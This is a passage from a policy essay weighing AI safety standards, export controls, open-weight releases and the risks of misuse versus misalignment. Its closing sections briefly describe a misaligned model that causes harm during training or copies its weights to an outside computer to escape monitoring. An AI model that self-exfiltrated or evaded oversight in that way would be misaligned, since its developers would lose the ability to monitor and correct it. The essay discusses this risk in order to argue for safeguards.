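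Britain's plan is at an even earlier stage. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The G20 includes China and the United States, so an agreement there could cover most of the leading developers. Nobody has yet negotiated the terms that would determine whether it binds them.

### Released models and foreign developers

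No standard can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. A law passed in 2027 would not make the open-weight models of 2026 any less dangerous, and they may become slightly more dangerous as people learn to get more out of them.

Models whose weights are already public limit how far standards can reduce risk, but that is a poor reason to allow more such releases. Defenders can gradually fix the software flaws that today's models can find. If today's models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the ones that matter most are still to come. Standards could also cover companies that rent out computing hardware, because few people own machines that can run a model of several terabytes.

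Industry-wide standards are harder to apply to foreign developers. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and California can do little under state law about a model that a company in Beijing publishes worldwide. The EU can keep a foreign company out of its market, but that does not stop a criminal from running the company's weights at home.

Amodei wants the United States to slow China down by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and acting against distillation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a longer American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

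The race model supports this reasoning up to a point. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead allows more caution. But export controls may also increase enmity. If they double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. Controls would work better alongside talks that lower enmity, which is one reason to take Amodei's third step seriously.

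Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It proposes a United Nations process to verify what developers are doing, drawing on decades of arms control experience, and a body with the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. These measures would deal with foreign developers more directly than export controls can, but they would take time to negotiate. Inspectors would also find a training run harder to detect than a missile silo, because its hardware looks much like that of any other large data centre. A narrower deal, in which each government bars its own companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, would be easier to check because anyone can see when weights have been published.

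### Whether standards serve the companies that ask for them

Critics of Amodei's plan have asked whether tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. The worry is reasonable, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford a $20 million audit that could bankrupt a start-up. The largest developers also have the most experts to send to meetings where officials draft the rules.

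A threshold can avoid much of the cost. Amodei's testing requirement would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which most start-ups never approach. Influence over the rules is harder to limit, especially when the rules are secret. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the decision.

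That framework was voluntary, and so is the accord, whose six signatories are to meet regularly to set best practices for AI safety. Large firms can therefore capture voluntary standards too. A published law at least lets smaller competitors see the rules and challenge them.

In the race model, a field with fewer competitors is usually safer. But the model leaves out the danger that a small group with a near-monopoly on powerful AI could use it to seize power. A standard that drives out every small developer might reduce accidents while increasing that risk.

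Voluntary standards can also help companies avoid stricter ones. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off" government intervention. This does no harm if the voluntary measures are as effective as the law would have been. If they are weaker, they may leave the public less protected by preventing a good law.

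Another complaint is that a company which calls for standards is shedding responsibility, because it can excuse itself for not being careful now by asking the government to make everyone careful. Anthropic's record gives this some support. It weakened its own commitments in February, but by November, according to InfoCom, Amodei was arguing that one company's retreat from voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. GovAI's reviewers had already pointed out that Anthropic's reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation than it was.

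The charge is weaker against a company that asks for rules it would find burdensome and keeps its existing responsibilities. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." A company trying to avoid responsibility would be more likely to ask for a federal law that blocks stricter state rules and protects companies that comply from lawsuits.

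Whether a company can justify waiting for a common standard depends largely on which guardrail it is leaving out. A long unilateral pause might achieve little if rivals carried on. Connecting monitoring software to an internal test is a far smaller burden and protects outsiders whatever other companies do, so the lack of a common standard doesn't excuse omitting it.

### How the case depends on which risk is larger

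If misuse is the larger risk, a standard's value is limited by how many models it covers, because attackers can switch to one it doesn't cover. A rule that binds only the leading American companies would delay attackers by several months, which helps more against hacking than against biological weapons.

The most valuable requirements would then be those that keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely. These include vetting customers before giving them access to advanced biology capabilities, testing models before anyone publishes their weights, and preventing model theft. Agreement with China would matter a great deal, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Resident evaluators would mainly help guard against misuse by insiders, and only if they could report to someone independent of both the company and the government that might want to misuse its models. Delaying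 the use of AI to improve its successors would help less directly, by postponing the abilities that open-weight developers later reproduce.

If misalignment is the larger risk, an incomplete standard can still reduce the danger substantially. In the earlier example of three developers that each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a rule that cut two of them to 0.5% would nearly halve the total risk, from 5.9% to 3.0%, even if the third ignored it. The objection about foreign developers is then much weaker, unless, as in the race model, the first very powerful system determines what happens to everyone. In that case, a single reckless winner would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

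Timing would also matter more than coverage. A misaligned model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, so an inspection just before release comes too late. The most important requirements would be monitoring during training, resident evaluators and delays before self-improvement. Rules about customers and published weights would matter less but still help, since a misaligned copy run by someone else can also do damage.

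Standards for misalignment are harder to enforce than standards for misuse because misalignment is harder to test for. An inspector can send a classifier a thousand dangerous requests and count how many get through, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model will pursue the wrong aim in a situation its developers never imagined. Regulators could require the best known precautions and limit what a model can access, but they could not certify that the model was safe. OpenAI's request that standards accommodate different technical approaches makes sense here, because if every company used the same method, all their models could fail together. However, that flexibility would also give companies more room to choose the easiest approach.

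Protecting model weights is worth requiring whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk. Security measures against theft also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to an outside computer, where its developer can't monitor it. A company that pays for these measures protects many people who will never be its customers.
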